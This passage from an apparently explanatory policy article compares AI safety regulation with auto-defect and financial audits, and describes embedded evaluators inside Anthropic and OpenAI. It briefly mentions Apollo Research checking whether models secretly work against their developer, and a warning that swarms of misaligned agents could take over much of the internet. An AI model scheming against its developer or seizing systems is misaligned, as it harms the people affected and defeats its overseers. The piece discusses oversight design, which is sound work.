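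Yet the screening did produce useful leads. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible air-bag problems, GM's Chevrolet Cobalt ranked fourth for fatal incidents. Human reviewers had already missed stronger evidence. In 2007 two employees read a file containing a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash, but neither noted the connection. The same year a panel rejected a proposal to investigate after an air-bag investigator argued that the Cobalt's complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

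Work Truck's *Audit report critical of fed safety investigations* says NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, which included checking how carmakers assign codes, testing the statistical methods on held-back data, and having outside experts review those methods. A later audit, quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*, found that the office had restructured and modernised its data systems but missed its deadlines for all five types of investigation the auditors examined. Krisher's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes* reported that the office still had no integrated computer system for its investigations and didn't consistently follow its own rules on priorities.

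An AI regulator could avoid the most easily avoided of these mistakes from the start. It could compare the number of reports it received with the number its program had read, and add invented reports with known faults to see whether the program flags them. It could also ask for the logs behind a random sample of reports each year. California will receive far fewer incident reports than the 78,000 consumer complaints that NHTSA received in 2014, so staff could read them all.

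### Why developers have weaker reasons to report honestly

A regulator can hire accountants from thousands of companies and audit firms, but most people who know how to test the strongest AI models work for the dozen companies that build them or for organisations that need those companies' permission to run tests. A regulator that antagonises a developer may lose access to the expertise it needs to judge the developer's reports.

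Developers are also racing each other, and careful testing takes time, during which a rival could release its model first. Governments face similar pressure. Federal officials worry about slowing American companies while Chinese ones catch up, and a state that enforces its law strictly may drive companies to leave or Congress to override the law. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, the heads of the leading AI companies were in Washington endorsing a federal approach that favors self-regulation.

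The penalties are small compared with the money at stake. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million, California's largest fine for a violation, about every eight minutes. If releasing a model one day sooner raised that day's revenue by 1%, Anthropic would gain about $1.8 million, so the California fine alone wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much more serious threat, equal to about 11 days' revenue.

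Selby's lies mostly hurt people who bought its shares, and they can sue or sell. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the patients it harms may have no connection with the developer. The damage could also far exceed the fine. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

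### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators may not need much automation, because there are so few AI developers. The SEC's review program has one person for about every 25 companies. Putting six people inside each of 12 AI developers would take 72 people. Close human supervision on that scale is cheap, and people inside a company can see things that no program reading its published reports could find.

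A program checking a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 would have had only the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages missing from that text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November. Apollo Research will look for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against the company, and METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and its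 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this work as a six-week pilot.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which differ a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* report METR's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

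| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely with pre-approved staff only |
| Publishing | No prior approval | No publishing what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
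| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| If the evaluator objects | It may say publicly that the cuts went too far | It may explain how the cuts limit its conclusions |

Critics say OpenAI's program falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

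The developers also choose their evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions, and its terms for METR are much looser. But it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, as does an auditor whose fees are paid by the company it audits.

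Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that the difference is fundamental. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, while the AI evaluators can only investigate and report. She concedes that examiners have failed to prevent major bank failures and have often grown too close to the banks they supervise.

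Hill is right about the power to give orders, but evaluators with METR's access could still help a regulator a lot by following up on what its software flags. If a program flagged Corran's missing test, an evaluator inside the company could probably find out within a day whether anyone had run it. But the regulator would need a legal right to ask the evaluator, whose agreement is currently with the developer. California may change this. An executive order Governor Newsom signed in September contemplates placing state-approved verifiers inside the leading AI companies, which would give the state some say over who the evaluators are.
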